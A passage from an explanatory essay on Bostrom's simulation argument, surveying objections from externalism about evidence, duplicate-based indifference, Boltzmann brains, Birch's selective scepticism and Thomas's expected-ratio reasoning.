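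Bostrom adds that he needs only approximate independence, given f_sim. If 99.9 per cent of people are simulated, and Rat's evidence is ten times more likely if she is human, she should still be 99 per cent confident that she is simulated. This considerably weakens the objection that nobody has *proved* independence. Nobody has proved that your memories and tastes are independent of the inert DNA in Bostrom's example either, and 60 per cent still seems the right credence there. Weatherson could reply that we know a good deal about DNA and very little about simulators, who may prefer to simulate some lives over others. That is a reason for caution about the exact figure, but it would support confidence in being human only if simulators had an enormous preference against simulating lives like ours.

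### Seeing a dagger and sim-seeing one

Approximate independence does not help if our evidence is something that a simulated person could not have. According to externalism about evidence, two people with the same experiences can have different evidence, because evidence can include facts about the world. Timothy Williamson, for example, identifies a person's evidence with what they know. Someone who sees a dagger knows that there is a dagger, but someone who "sim-sees a sim-dagger", in Weatherson's phrase, does not, even if it looks exactly the same to her. So if Rat is human, her evidence may entail that she is not simulated, in which case no majority of simulated people could outweigh it.

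Weatherson points out that one need not be an externalist to hold that our evidence rules out our being simulated. W. V. O. Quine took our evidence to be the stimulation of our sense organs. If Rat's evidence is that light is irritating her eyes, it rules out her being a simulated person, because simulated people have no eyes.

The obvious objection is that a simulated person would feel just as sure of not being simulated. In *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson replies that people in one situation may be unable to tell it from another, even though people in the other can tell the difference. He can safely walk down steep steps after two martinis but not after four. After four he can't tell that his abilities have changed, but after two he may still be able to tell that he is safe. Likewise, a simulated person's inability to detect the simulation doesn't show that an unsimulated person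 can't tell that they aren't simulated.

Weatherson holds that it is permissible to give a hypothesis high credence if there is no good reason against doing so, and that Bostrom has given no such reason. Rat can therefore rationally be very confident that she is human, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated. Weatherson does not conclude that she *must* be this confident.

Bostrom answers that in a mostly simulated world "illusions are ubiquitous", as Thomas quotes him. Almost everyone there has perceptions that mislead if taken at face value, so anyone who knows that f_sim is high loses the knowledge that was supposed to set her apart from simulated people. Similarly, a person who sees a dagger in an ordinary room knows that one is there, but a visitor to a hall of mirrors who knows that nearly every apparent dagger is a reflection cannot trust her eyes, even when she is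 looking at the real one.

An externalist can accept this verdict on the hall but resist the comparison. The visitor could easily have been looking at a reflection, and has probably just been fooled by several. An unsimulated person has never been fooled in this way, because only other people have the illusions. But other people's illusions can matter. Suppose I am one of 100 volunteers in an experiment and learn that 99 of us took a pill that makes white walls look red. I should then doubt that the wall I see is red, even if I am the one who took the placebo. The externalist has to say that this is because I could easily have taken the pill, whereas no unsimulated person could easily have been a simulated one. The dispute then depends on whether a statistic about people who share one's experiences can undermine knowledge by itself.

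Eric Schwitzgebel argued the externalist side in his 2011 exchange with Bostrom. Suppose that 10,000 deluded people have thought they were Napoleon, and that Napoleon knows this. He should not lower his credence that he is Napoleon to 1 in 10,000, because his grounds for thinking so differ from theirs. Similarly, the one unsimulated person among many simulated people might have grounds that the others lack. Schwitzgebel admits important disanalogies. An obvious one is that Napoleon has an army that obeys him, and few of the deluded people have similar experiences. Napoleon's case therefore fails the bland principle's proviso on any theory of evidence.

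Bostrom replied that credence should vary continuously with the situation, and he imagined someone who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If this person is always confident that he is outside, he will lose money by betting on it. If he pays 90 cents each morning for a ticket that pays $1 when he is outside, he spends $1.80 every two days and gets back $1. This is a better argument against externalism than bets across a whole population, because the same person bears all the losses. But his case also resembles the hall of mirrors, since his perceptions mislead him half the time.

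A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog gave the standard externalist answer about bets, which is that the real Napoleon should bet that he is Napoleon and people with the delusion that they are Napoleon should bet that they are not. If everyone followed this advice, hardly anyone would go broke. That is true, but the deluded cannot tell which advice applies to them, and Bostrom's principle is meant for people in that position.

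### A vast and mostly lifeless universe

Daggers and eyes may be poor examples for the externalist. As Thomas notes, Bostrom and Chalmers have argued that people in a sufficiently rich simulation do have real eyes, made of computation. If so, knowing that one has eyes does not show that one is unsimulated. Thomas therefore considers a fact that a simulation is more likely to fake. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and that vast expanses of it were lifeless for much of that time. Simulators could save resources by building only a small inhabited region and making the rest merely look vast and lifeless.

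Anyone who reasons from a reference class faces a dilemma. If the class contains only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, few of its members are simulated. If it contains everyone whose universe looks that way, it leaves out my knowledge that my universe really is that way, which is evidence that I am not simulated.

Thomas sees three ways to avoid this problem, apart from arguing that simulators would simulate the whole universe. One is to reject externalism and say that my evidence is only that the universe appears vast and mostly lifeless. We can safely include that evidence in the definition of the class, because most simulated people could share it.

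Thomas prefers an externalist view of evidence, so he also considers arguing that I do not know the universe is as it appears. Bostrom's version of this response appeals to knowledge that f_sim is high, but Thomas cannot do the same because his argument relies only on a high expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. He argues instead that, if the expected ratio is high, appearances alone make it very likely that I am simulated, and hence very unlikely that my universe is really vast and lifeless. He thinks it plausible that one cannot know something so improbable on the basis of how things appear, though he admits he has no compelling argument for this.

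Finally, he considers a partial retreat. Perhaps an unsimulated person can know that the universe is vast and lifeless, and this evidence does support confidence that she is not simulated. It might still be reasonable for her to have credences that do not match her evidence, or to give up the belief, because she is unusually badly placed to judge whether she has such evidence. Externalists may then be right about what the evidence supports, but their theory loses most of its use, because a careful person who cannot be sure what her evidence is ought to keep her credence closer to the odds.

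### Exact duplicates

The case for indifference should be strongest where simulated people are exact copies of us. Adam Elga defended a principle for such cases in a 2004 article. It requires equal credence in any two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and involve indistinguishable experiences. In Elga's example, a villain called Dr Evil is threatening to destroy the Earth from a distant base when he receives a message from his enemies. They have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base on Earth, and will torture the duplicate unless Dr Evil surrenders. The duplicate is reading the same message. Dr Evil should therefore be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate, which gives him a strong reason to surrender.

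*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) sets out Elga's argument for the principle. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. In one version, both men wake whatever the result. In another, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes in the second version has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. This implies that, in the first version, "heads, and I am Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". The coin's chance does not depend on who one is, so "heads, and I am Al" is also one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". Being Al and being the duplicate are therefore equally likely given tails, and so equally likely overall.

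Weatherson disputes the claim that the man who wakes has learned nothing relevant. He has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He had a definite probability for the coin before, but never one for being Al, and now that the two are linked, he no longer has one for the coin either. Weatherson compares this to the case of Jane, who knows that Mack picks horses by rolling a fair die but knows nothing about the six horses in the race. When she hears that Mack has won, she no longer has a definite probability for how the die landed, because it must have picked the fastest horse.

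The algebra supports Elga in that a credence of 0.1 in heads stays unchanged on waking only if being Al and being the duplicate were equally likely to begin with. Someone who began 90 per cent confident of being Al, however the coin landed, would wake with a credence of one half in heads. So Elga's intuition about the coin can hardly persuade anyone who doubts indifference.

Instead of equal credences, Weatherson recommends the same range of values, say from 0.2 to 0.8, for being Al and for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without turning ignorance into a precise number. It also avoids a problem that arises with infinitely many duplicates, where Elga's principle gives a person zero credence in being any particular one, although she is certain to be one of them. But a person whose credence in SIM ranges from near 0 to near 1 is not confident that she is human. Weatherson's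 2005 proposal therefore allows her to suspend judgement, whereas his 2003 paper allowed her to be confident that she is human.

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends a refined form of indifference, which says that you should give equal credence to being each person in a given world whom your evidence allows you to be. The recent debate over this principle concerns Boltzmann brains, which are assembled by chance fluctuations in otherwise empty space, complete with false memories. Some leading cosmological models predict that they will eventually outnumber ordinary brains, even among brains with experiences exactly like yours.

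Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argue that evidence for such a universe would be no evidence that one is a Boltzmann brain. Writing BB for "I am a Boltzmann brain", OO for "I am an ordinary observer" and E for my total evidence, they use Bayes' theorem:

Pr(BB | E) / Pr(OO | E) = Pr(BB) / Pr(OO) × Pr(E | BB) / Pr(E | OO)

If the odds that I am a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100 before I considered my evidence E, then E would have to be 100 times as likely if I am a Boltzmann brain as if I am not to make the odds even. But E is less likely if I am one, because a Boltzmann brain's experiences are random and mine are orderly.

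This second step does not carry over to simulations. An ancestor-simulation gives its inhabitants orderly experiences, so the last ratio would be about 1, and the result would depend almost entirely on the odds one started with. Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that one may start out confident of not being radically deceived. Bostrom's opponents would need to assume that one may also start out confident of not being simulated, which the bland principle rules out once f_sim is high.

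Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argued that indifference has absurd results. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99 per cent of brains with my evidence are Boltzmann brains. They derived that my credence in H must stay below one half, whatever I observe, even *supposing that I am an ordinary observer*. The derivation relies on the seemingly harmless premise that if I am a Boltzmann brain, my experiences are random and so give me no evidence about H, which remains improbable.

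Pittard's *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* shows that this premise can fail. Suppose a machine tests 1,000 brains chosen at random from all those with orderly experiences and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. I see the number 1,000. Even if ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains a thousand to one, almost everyone who sees that number will be a Boltzmann brain. An ordinary observer has less than a 1 in 10^3000 chance of seeing it, while a Boltzmann brain that hallucinates the display has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hallucinating that number. H concerns only brains with my evidence, so it can be very probable even where Boltzmann brains are rare.

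Those who raised the objection no longer support it. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (2026), Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues concede that Pittard and another critic, Hughes, are right about its questionable assumptions, and that what remains of it shows only the sceptical consequence everyone already expected. They still want to avoid that consequence, which they extend to simulations. If a theory implies that most people with exactly my evidence are simulated, indifference does not let me both accept the theory and believe that I am an ordinary person with many simulated duplicates.

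They therefore explore a bias against being deceived, which gives each deceived observer only a fraction of the credence that an undeceived one in the same world receives. The bias would have to be severe to make much difference. If simulation counts as deception and each original has 999 simulated duplicates, a tenfold discount still leaves one 99 per cent confident of being simulated. The bias also has odd effects in ordinary life. Suppose I know that I am about to open my eyes and see a wall that looks red, and that there is a tiny chance that trick lighting is the cause. On the simplest version of the bias, opening my eyes makes me more confident that the lighting is normal, although I see exactly what I knew I would see.

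Dogramaci and colleagues also distinguish indifference among everyone in a world from a weaker principle that applies only to people with the same evidence. They think Elga had the weaker principle in mind. Someone who accepts only that principle can begin with an extremely high credence that nobody shares her exact evidence. If she came to believe that she had a perfect duplicate, she would be indifferent about which of the two she was. But most of the simulated people in Bostrom's count lead lives that differ from hers, and the weaker principle does not require her to give any weight to their number.

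## Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

A person with no evidence against being simulated still needs a reason to think that f_sim is high. Bostrom's reason is his estimate of the power of future computers, which he bases on the laws of physics. But if I am simulated, the physics I observe belongs to the simulation, and the people running it may have slower computers or different laws of physics. The argument then seems to go in a circle. My evidence about computers suggests that f_sim may be high, so by the bland principle I suspect that I am simulated, and I therefore distrust the evidence. Once I distrust it, I have no reason to think that f_sim is high or to suspect that I am simulated, so the evidence seems trustworthy again.

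### Computers inside a simulation

Anthony Brueckner held in 2008 that the probability that a large majority of people are simulated is "inscrutable", as Thomas reports. He also argued that simulated people could not add to their own numbers by running simulations, because they only seem to build computers. Similarly, a brain in a vat that hallucinates building another brain in a vat has not built one.

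Bostrom complained in 2009 that Brueckner had misquoted him. He had written that simulated civilizations "may" run simulations of their own, and Brueckner had changed "may" to "will". His estimate also did not depend on these nested simulations. If they make each first-level simulation need more resources, the people outside may run fewer first-level simulations, so the total number of simulations could go up or down.

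Bostrom replied to Brueckner that a person who dreams of a program does not run it, but when a simulated person writes a program, that changes what the underlying machine does. A small Java program can imitate a computer that runs another Java program, and every calculation in the chain really takes place. Anyone who grants that a computer could be conscious, as Brueckner did for the sake of argument, has no reason to deny consciousness to minds in a simulation within a simulation.

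Bostrom is right about this, so a simulated person who uses a computer learns something about the world outside. Suppose my laptop factors a very long number that I chose, and I check the factors by multiplication. Unless somebody tampered with my checking, a real computer somewhere did that work. This doesn't show that the computers outside are at least as powerful as those we believe possible, because nobody has tested a planet-sized computer. We predict its power from physics, and simulators can make such a prediction look correct without having a machine that powerful.

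### Birch's three assumptions

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, turned the worry into a set of three assumptions that cannot all be true:

1. Good evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
2. Impoverished evidence: nothing I know bears on whether I am simulated, so I have no evidence that my two hands are physically real.
3. Parity: my evidence about my own body is at least as good as my evidence about the limits of computing.

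To defend his three propositions, Bostrom needs to assume that I can know what a planet-sized computer can do. He also needs to assume that I cannot know that I have real hands, or the bland principle would not apply. Birch asks how I could know about the computer if I cannot know about my hands.

If Bostrom gives up the second assumption, his three propositions still stand as a claim about the population. But my hands are then evidence that I am not simulated, and the fraction of the population that is simulated no longer determines my credence that I am.

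To give up the third, he must explain why my evidence about computing is still good when my evidence about my hands is not. He might say that the limits of computing are the same whatever a computer is made of. Birch answers that Bostrom's paper suggests otherwise, since it mentions that nuclear matter or plasma might compute faster than ordinary materials.

Exact duplicates better explain how I could doubt whether I am simulated without doubting my evidence about physics. Suppose I have a simulated copy with exactly my experiences, and the original's experiences are accurate. Both of us then have the same true beliefs about physics, and we are ignorant only of which one we are. Birch accepts that doubt could be confined in this way, but only if the match is perfect. If bananas look a different colour to the copy, I can't know what colour they are without knowing which of the two I am.

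Most of the simulated people in Bostrom's count are not exact copies of anyone. He needs a weaker claim for them, that simulated experiences are generally as reliable a guide to the limits of computing as unsimulated ones. Birch sees no reason to believe this, because posthuman civilizations might enjoy creating people whose apparent physics allows far more computing than real physics does.

There is some reason to believe that the physics observed inside an ancestor-simulation matches the simulators' own. Ancestor-simulations repeat the simulators' past, so scientists inside them should discover roughly what the simulators' ancestors discovered, and changing the physics would make the history inaccurate. But we expect large numbers of ancestor-simulations only because of what our own physics implies computers can do. So this reasoning shows that the argument is consistent if our physics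 is accurate, but gives no independent reason to think that it is.

### When only non-carriers hear the truth

Bostrom's own answer, in his FAQ, comes closest to giving up the first assumption. If we are in a simulation, he argues, the underlying reality permits simulations and the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original argument applies. Either way, he concludes, at least one of the three propositions is true.

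The first half works only if the third proposition says that *we* are simulated. Our being simulated would not imply that f_sim is close to 1, because, as Birch points out, our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. So the result has four options: I am simulated, or one of the three propositions about civilizations and populations is true. Birch has two minor complaints about this version. Its defender must rule out evil demons and brains in vats without also ruling out simulations. It also starts from doubt about physics, whereas the original was meant to persuade people who trust physics.

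His main complaint is that the four-way version tells me only what f_sim is *if I am not simulated*. To get from there to a credence, Bostrom would need a new principle:

Cr(SIM | if not SIM, then f_sim = x) ≥ x

Birch tests the bland indifference principle by altering Bostrom's example of the inert DNA sequence S. I hear that 60 per cent of people carry S, but I know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If I am a carrier, the real share could be anything. Birch doubts that my credence in being a carrier must be at least 0.6. I have reason to trust the figure only if I have reason to think I am a non-carrier, and in that case I have other relevant evidence, so indifference should not set my credence.

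However, the new principle follows from the old one, as readers pointed out to Birch in an online discussion of his paper. The statement "if I am not simulated, then f_sim = x" can be true in two ways. Either f_sim is x, and my credence in SIM should be x, or f_sim is something else and I am simulated, and my credence should be 1. If w is my credence in the first case, given that the statement is true, my credence in SIM is

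x × w + 1 × (1 − w)

This is never less than x. For x = 0.6 and w = 0.5, it is 0.8.

Birch conceded that he had formulated the principle wrongly, but replied that the conditional statement leaves out part of my evidence. It also appears to me that f_sim has a certain value, and such appearances are more likely to be accurate if I am not simulated. He therefore rewrote the principle so that the two cases are "f_sim is x and my evidence about it is accurate" and "f_sim is not x and my evidence about it is misleading". The bland principle does not specify what my credence should be in the first case.

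He has a point, as a numerical version of the gene example shows. Suppose that the share of carriers is equally likely to be 60 or 20 per cent, that non-carriers always hear the true figure, and that carriers hear one of the two at random. Take 100 people in each case. If the share is 60 per cent, all 40 non-carriers and 30 of the 60 carriers hear "60 per cent". If it is 20 per cent, 10 of the 20 carriers hear "60 per cent" and no non-carriers do. Across both cases, 40 carriers and 40 non-carriers hear it, so if I hear it, my credence that I am a carrier should be 0.5 rather than 0.6.

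But in this example the original rule fails too. Even if I confirm that the share is 60 per cent, 30 carriers and 40 non-carriers heard the right figure, so my credence that I am a carrier should be about 0.43. Hearing the right figure is evidence of being a non-carrier, which violates the rule's proviso. Birch's correction therefore amounts to the claim that our evidence about computing violates the proviso in the same way.

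How much Birch's objection matters depends on how many simulated people have accurate evidence about what computers can do. If the simulated majority is large enough, the odds of being simulated stay high even when only one simulated person in a thousand sees physics that provides such evidence. The objection weakens our estimate of f_sim more than it weakens the step from f_sim to the credence that one is simulated.

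### Freak observers

Crawford uses the same reasoning to reach a rival conclusion. On some cosmological models, freak observers such as Boltzmann brains keep forming long after the last computer has decayed, so they outnumber simulated and unsimulated people alike. By Bostrom's reasoning, I should then be almost certain that I am a freak observer, and I cannot also be almost certain that I am simulated. Crawford concludes that the reasoning is faulty.

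Bostrom replies that the cosmological models may be at fault, and that cosmologists now mostly use the problem of freak observers to rule such models out. The bland principle does not contradict itself here. If most observers with experiences like mine are freak observers, only a small fraction of observers with such experiences are simulated. The principle then gives SIM a low credence, but it also implies that I am probably a freak observer.

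The comparison with freak observers also shows how an argument can undermine its own evidence. If I accept one of these models and conclude that I am a Boltzmann brain, I must think that the astronomical data supporting the model were generated at random. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* calls this position "cognitively unstable". A simulated person's evidence about physics, by contrast, may be a faithful copy of evidence that the simulators' ancestors had. A theory on which most people are simulated can therefore be both true and supported by those people's evidence, but only if the simulators give them accurate evidence about physics.

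Crawford's more general claim, that evidence of simulated people is no reason to think I am one of them, is hard to accept when the simulated people are exact duplicates of me. In one such case, a scientist is in a room with a button that will create nine simulated people, each with exactly the experiences she is having there. As she reaches for the button, she reasons that she cannot be one of the nine, since she is about to create them. The nine reason the same way, and they are wrong. Learning that the copies will see slightly different random flecks of light should not make her more confident that she isn't simulated.

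But the scientist expects nine copies only because she believes her machine works, and if she is a copy, her button may do nothing. So Crawford still has to explain why I should trust what I know about simulations in my future while doubting that this future is mine.

### The expected ratio

Thomas answers by making the assumption explicit. Suppose that I am not simulated. Then my evidence about physics, computers and human motives is evidence about the unsimulated world, and I can use it to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. Thomas proves that if the bland principle holds and the rest of my evidence makes no difference,

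odds of SIM ≥ expected ratio, supposing that I am not simulated

In his example, if I am not simulated, there is a 0.9 probability that there are no simulated people and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The odds must be at least 10 to 1. If "there are many simulated people and I am not one of them" gets one unit of credence, then "there are no simulated people" must get nine, because it is nine times as likely on the supposition that I am not simulated. The bland principle requires 100 units for "there are many simulated people and I am one of them", since there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. SIM therefore gets 100 units and its opposite gets 10. The odds could be higher, because there may be other ways of being simulated that the example leaves out.

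This avoids the circularity, since Thomas trusts physics only on the supposition that he is not simulated. It also makes a stronger case for SIM than Bostrom did. Suppose that an asteroid will almost certainly kill everyone, but there is one chance in a million that humanity survives and creates a trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one. If those are the probabilities for an unsimulated person, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is a million to one. I should then be almost certain that I am simulated, even with overwhelming evidence that our descendants will never run a simulation.

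One can accept the bland principle and resist. Compare two people, Ana and Ben, who both consider the possibilities in Thomas's example and ignore all others. Ana's credence that there are many simulated people is 10 per cent *supposing that she is not simulated*. Ben's is 10 per cent outright, before he supposes anything about himself. Their credences should be:

| Possibility | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
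| No simulated people | 8.2% | 90% |
| Many, and I am not one of them | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Many, and I am one of them | 90.9% | 9.9% |

Both follow the bland principle, since each thinks the odds of being simulated are 100 to 1 if there are many simulated people. Both also satisfy Thomas's inequality. If Ben learns that he is not simulated, his credence that there are many simulated people drops from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The ratio of simulated to unsimulated people he should then expect is only 0.11, the same as his odds of being simulated before he learned this. They disagree about which credence the scientific evidence fixes at 10 per cent.

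Thomas can say that the evidence must determine Ana's credence, because only an unsimulated person's evidence is directly about the unsimulated world. Ben's reaction to the news is also strange. He learns nothing about computers or about what posthumans would want, yet he becomes 99.9 per cent confident that nobody will ever run the simulations. This resembles the serpent's promise in Bostrom's Adam and Eve thought experiment.

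But Ana's position is also odd, because she thinks simulations are unlikely if she is unsimulated, yet her overall credence that they exist is about 92 per cent. She would get the same figures by starting from Ben's 90 and 10 per cent and weighting each possibility by how many people it contains. This weighting rule is the self-indication assumption, and Bostrom's best-known objection to it is the presumptuous philosopher. In this thought experiment, physicists are about to test two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Thomas does not assume this rule, but fixing the conditional credence has the same effect in his example.

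Bostrom's view is closer to Ben's. Bostrom divides his credence between the three propositions outright, and in his original abstract he concludes that we are wrong to think there is a significant chance that we will become posthumans who run ancestor-simulations "unless we are currently living in a simulation". On this view, an unsimulated person should think that high values of f_sim are very unlikely. The bland principle and the rules of probability cannot settle whether Ana or Ben is right.

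### Starting from before the evidence

Some defenders of the simulation argument now think its starting point is the problem. In its usual form, the argument starts with our ordinary picture of the world and adds many future simulations, after which we supposedly can no longer tell where we are in the picture. But usually we can, because we built the picture from what we see around us. Mine started with my room and the books on my shelf. If historians will have lost all record of those books, none of the simulated people in the picture has them, so I can still tell which person is me.

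It is hard to say why this way out seems too easy. Suppose that our descendants will simulate only squid-people with tentacles. On our ordinary picture, I have arms and every simulated person has tentacles, so I am not simulated. The books are the same kind of evidence as the arms. To revive the simulation argument, I have to set aside what I know about the simulated people's experiences but keep what I know about how many of them there are, which is the selective scepticism that Birch complained of.

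The alternative is to ask how likely different worlds were before one observed anything. Consider a world with one unsimulated history and nine imperfect simulations of it, where my bookshelf exists in exactly one of the ten. This world has ten possible versions, each with the shelf in a different history. They should begin with equal probability, because the books are no more likely to be in the unsimulated history than in any given simulation. I see the same books in all ten versions, so looking at my shelf doesn't change their relative probabilities. If I now give 5 per cent to the version in which my shelf is unsimulated, I must give 45 per cent to the other nine together. This reproduces the bland principle's odds of nine to one without treating my experiences as unknown. It also explains why I should doubt where I am and not how many simulations there are, since I had no reason to favour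 one location over another before I looked.

Defenders of an argument that compares worlds still have to say which worlds are similar enough to deserve equal probability. A world where humans simulate squid-people who wrongly expect to simulate some third species has the same structure as one where that third species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people. It is less obvious that these two worlds are equally likely than that my books could be in any of ten histories. Now suppose that we plan to simulate only people much happier than ourselves. The matching possibility is that we are the happy simulations of much unhappier people who are not simulated. To compare the two, one needs a view about how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds. That view may depend on how one measures happiness, which is Bertrand's problem again. Bostrom avoided this problem by applying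 his principle only to the question of which observer one is, but an argument that compares worlds cannot avoid it that way.

Comparisons between worlds of different sizes bring back the dispute between Ana and Ben. Suppose nobody ever runs a simulation in one world, while a much larger world contains trillions of simulated people who all see evidence that nobody ever will. If the larger world starts out a million times less likely but contains a trillion times as many people with evidence like mine, then weighting each world by the number of such people makes the larger one a million times more likely. Hardly any evidence against simulations could then count for much. Defenders can instead compare only worlds with equal populations. They then keep the conclusion that either f_sim is not high or we are probably simulated, but give up Thomas's argument for SIM itself.

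One can also reject the equal starting probabilities. Schwarz holds that simulation scenarios deserve negligible credence before any evidence, because our empirical methods do not work in them. We would have access only to the simulated layer, and "layers of reality should not be multiplied without necessity." He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes in the simulation, but sees no need to argue on a sceptic's terms.

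Simplicity is a good reason to give low credence to worlds with many layers. It is a weaker reason for someone who already expects our descendants to run trillions of simulations, since she already believes in the extra layer. Placing her in that layer instead of the top one does not make her world more complex. To stay confident that she is unsimulated, she needs a prior bias towards the top layer large enough to outweigh the trillions of simulations, and simplicity alone does not provide one.
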